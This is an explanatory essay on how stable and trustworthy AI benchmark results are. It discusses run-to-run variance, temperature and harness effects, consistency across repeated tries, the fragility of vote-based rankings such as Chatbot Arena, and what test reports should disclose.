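The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME'24 and two other tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both AIME'24 and AIME'25. They conclude that FastCuRL's gain didn't carry over significantly to the 2025 questions, and suspect that its training suited the older test too closely. That seems a little harsh, since FastCuRL led by 4.7 points on the 2025 test and the standard error from run-to-run variation is only about two. The bigger weakness is that the test has only 30 questions, which are too few to settle whether the gain carried over.

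Changing the temperature setting also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Each figure averages only three runs, so chance may explain much of that gap.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model before comparing models. This is fairer than using one temperature that happens to suit one of them, but testers should choose each temperature using questions that are not in the test. If they try ten temperatures on the test itself and report the best score, they will inflate the result, just as they would by reporting the best of ten random seeds.

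### Right once or right every time?

An average score doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time. Suppose one model has a 95% chance of being right on every question, independently on each try. Another always gets the same 95% of questions right and always fails the other 5%. Both score 95% on a single try. If a question counts only when all five tries are right, the first model's score falls to 77%:

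0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The second model still scores 95%. Which is better depends on the use. Someone who can check the answers may prefer the first model, since asking again will usually fix a mistake. The second is more predictable, so its users can learn which questions not to ask it.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues used ten runs of each task to estimate how often an agent would succeed at least once in five tries and how often it would succeed in all five. The last column shows the share of tasks an agent would solve in all five tries if every task were equally hard.

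| Agent | Average of single tries | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times | All five, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Devstral-2 reliably solves about half of the tasks and fails about a quarter even with five tries. Luck matters mostly for the remaining quarter.

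*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeats and versions, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five could get at least one of four answers right in every family, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether.

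Scattered errors would produce a drop of about this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four right answers in a row 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If the errors had been confined to a few families that the model always failed, the stricter score would have stayed near 97%.

Humanity's First Exam probably makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they are. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so if new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the selection may have slightly favoured OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). That score is also uncertain by four or five points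 either way because the exam has only 136 question families.

An AI system's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tests vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times, and the agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Half of the cases were therefore unstable, though the paper describes them as a small set.

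In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers repeated tasks for which a benchmark had already saved a score. Recorded passes tended to score lower the second time, and recorded failures higher. Luck probably helped decide the first results, as it did in the studies that SCORE replicated. Claude Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five tries, but passed only 12 of them every time.

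### Votes, graders and wordings

Some rankings depend on people's preferences. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which θ is a model's score:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by one unit has a 73% chance. The computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes.

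In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader, using a method that their co-author Broderick had helped develop for other data. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough. In those votes, the second-place model, GPT-4-1106-preview, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Losing to a much weaker model lowers a model's score more than losing to a close rival.

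| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI votes | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI votes | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Chatbot Arena's ranking still has some value despite its fragility. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so it is sensible to treat them as tied. The basketball ranking is almost as fragile, even though the results of the games are undisputed. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is less fragile because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and larger gaps between them may be part of the reason.

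Replacing human graders with an AI doesn't settle which ranking is right. Huang and colleagues found that neither human nor AI votes were consistently more fragile. In *LUDIUS*, the AI grader agreed with the majority of three people on about 90% of the items they checked, roughly as often as the people agreed with one another. This is better evidence of the grader's accuracy than its identical scores on the second grading, since a grader can repeat its own mistakes.

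Even when graders agree, a ranking can depend on other choices, such as the wording of the request. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent alien creatures, and three AI judges scored how far the creatures departed from familiar animals. The judges agreed closely, but the order of the models was only partly the same after researchers reworded the request. The paper advises everyone to use the exact original wording, which makes scores comparable. But the ranking still depends on that wording, and a user will probably write a different one.

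Some perturbations should change how a model behaves. *LUDIUS* gave models a set of social norms to follow and then reversed the norms. The models passed 56 of 57 episodes under the reversed norms that they had passed under the original ones. This is good evidence that they were following the instructions and not just repeating habits from training.

### Tests of scientific agents

Tests of research ability combine many of these problems, because each run is long and expensive and there are few tasks. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent attempted real AI research projects and beat the best method it had been given in 1 of 15 runs. Suppose another agent succeeded in 3 of 15. If the two were equally good, chance would split the four successes at least that unevenly about 60% of the time, so the result would be very weak evidence that the second agent is better.

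*Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six scientific benchmarks. Improvements from careful engineering were similar across runs, while those that depended on a new insight varied more. The paper does not use these results to rank agents and looks mainly for the best idea from any run.

Counting the best of several tries makes sense for a scientist who can test an AI system's ideas and discard the bad ones. It is a poor basis for saying that one model is better than another unless both had the same number of tries. For example, an agent with a 1 in 15 chance of success per run has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, while an agent twice as likely to succeed per run has only a 13% chance in a single run.

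### What a test report should state

Other people can judge how stable a score is if the testers report:

- the exact model version, the date, the temperature and other settings, the prompts, and the agent program
- how they chose the tasks, including whether they kept only those that some model had failed
- the number of tasks and runs, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- the spread between runs, and separately the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks
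- the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time, with the number of tries
- the scores with at least one other wording, grader and agent program, and whether the order of the models changed
- the models' answers and the graders' decisions, so that others can grade them again

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting such measures separately rather than as one combined score, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI researchers to preregister their experiments and publish negative results. Preregistration would be especially useful here, because a developer who tries several prompts and agent programs can easily report only the combination that scored best.

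Testing every combination would cost too much, so testers have to decide where extra runs are most useful. They should usually try a second agent program before doing a thirty-sixth run with the first. For Devstral-2, they could briefly report that the model solved an average of 63.5% of 500 tasks with nano-agent, with ten runs ranging from 61.8% to 65.0%. They could add that it solved 49.1% of the tasks five times out of five, and that its average fell to 34.9% with R2E-Gym instead.
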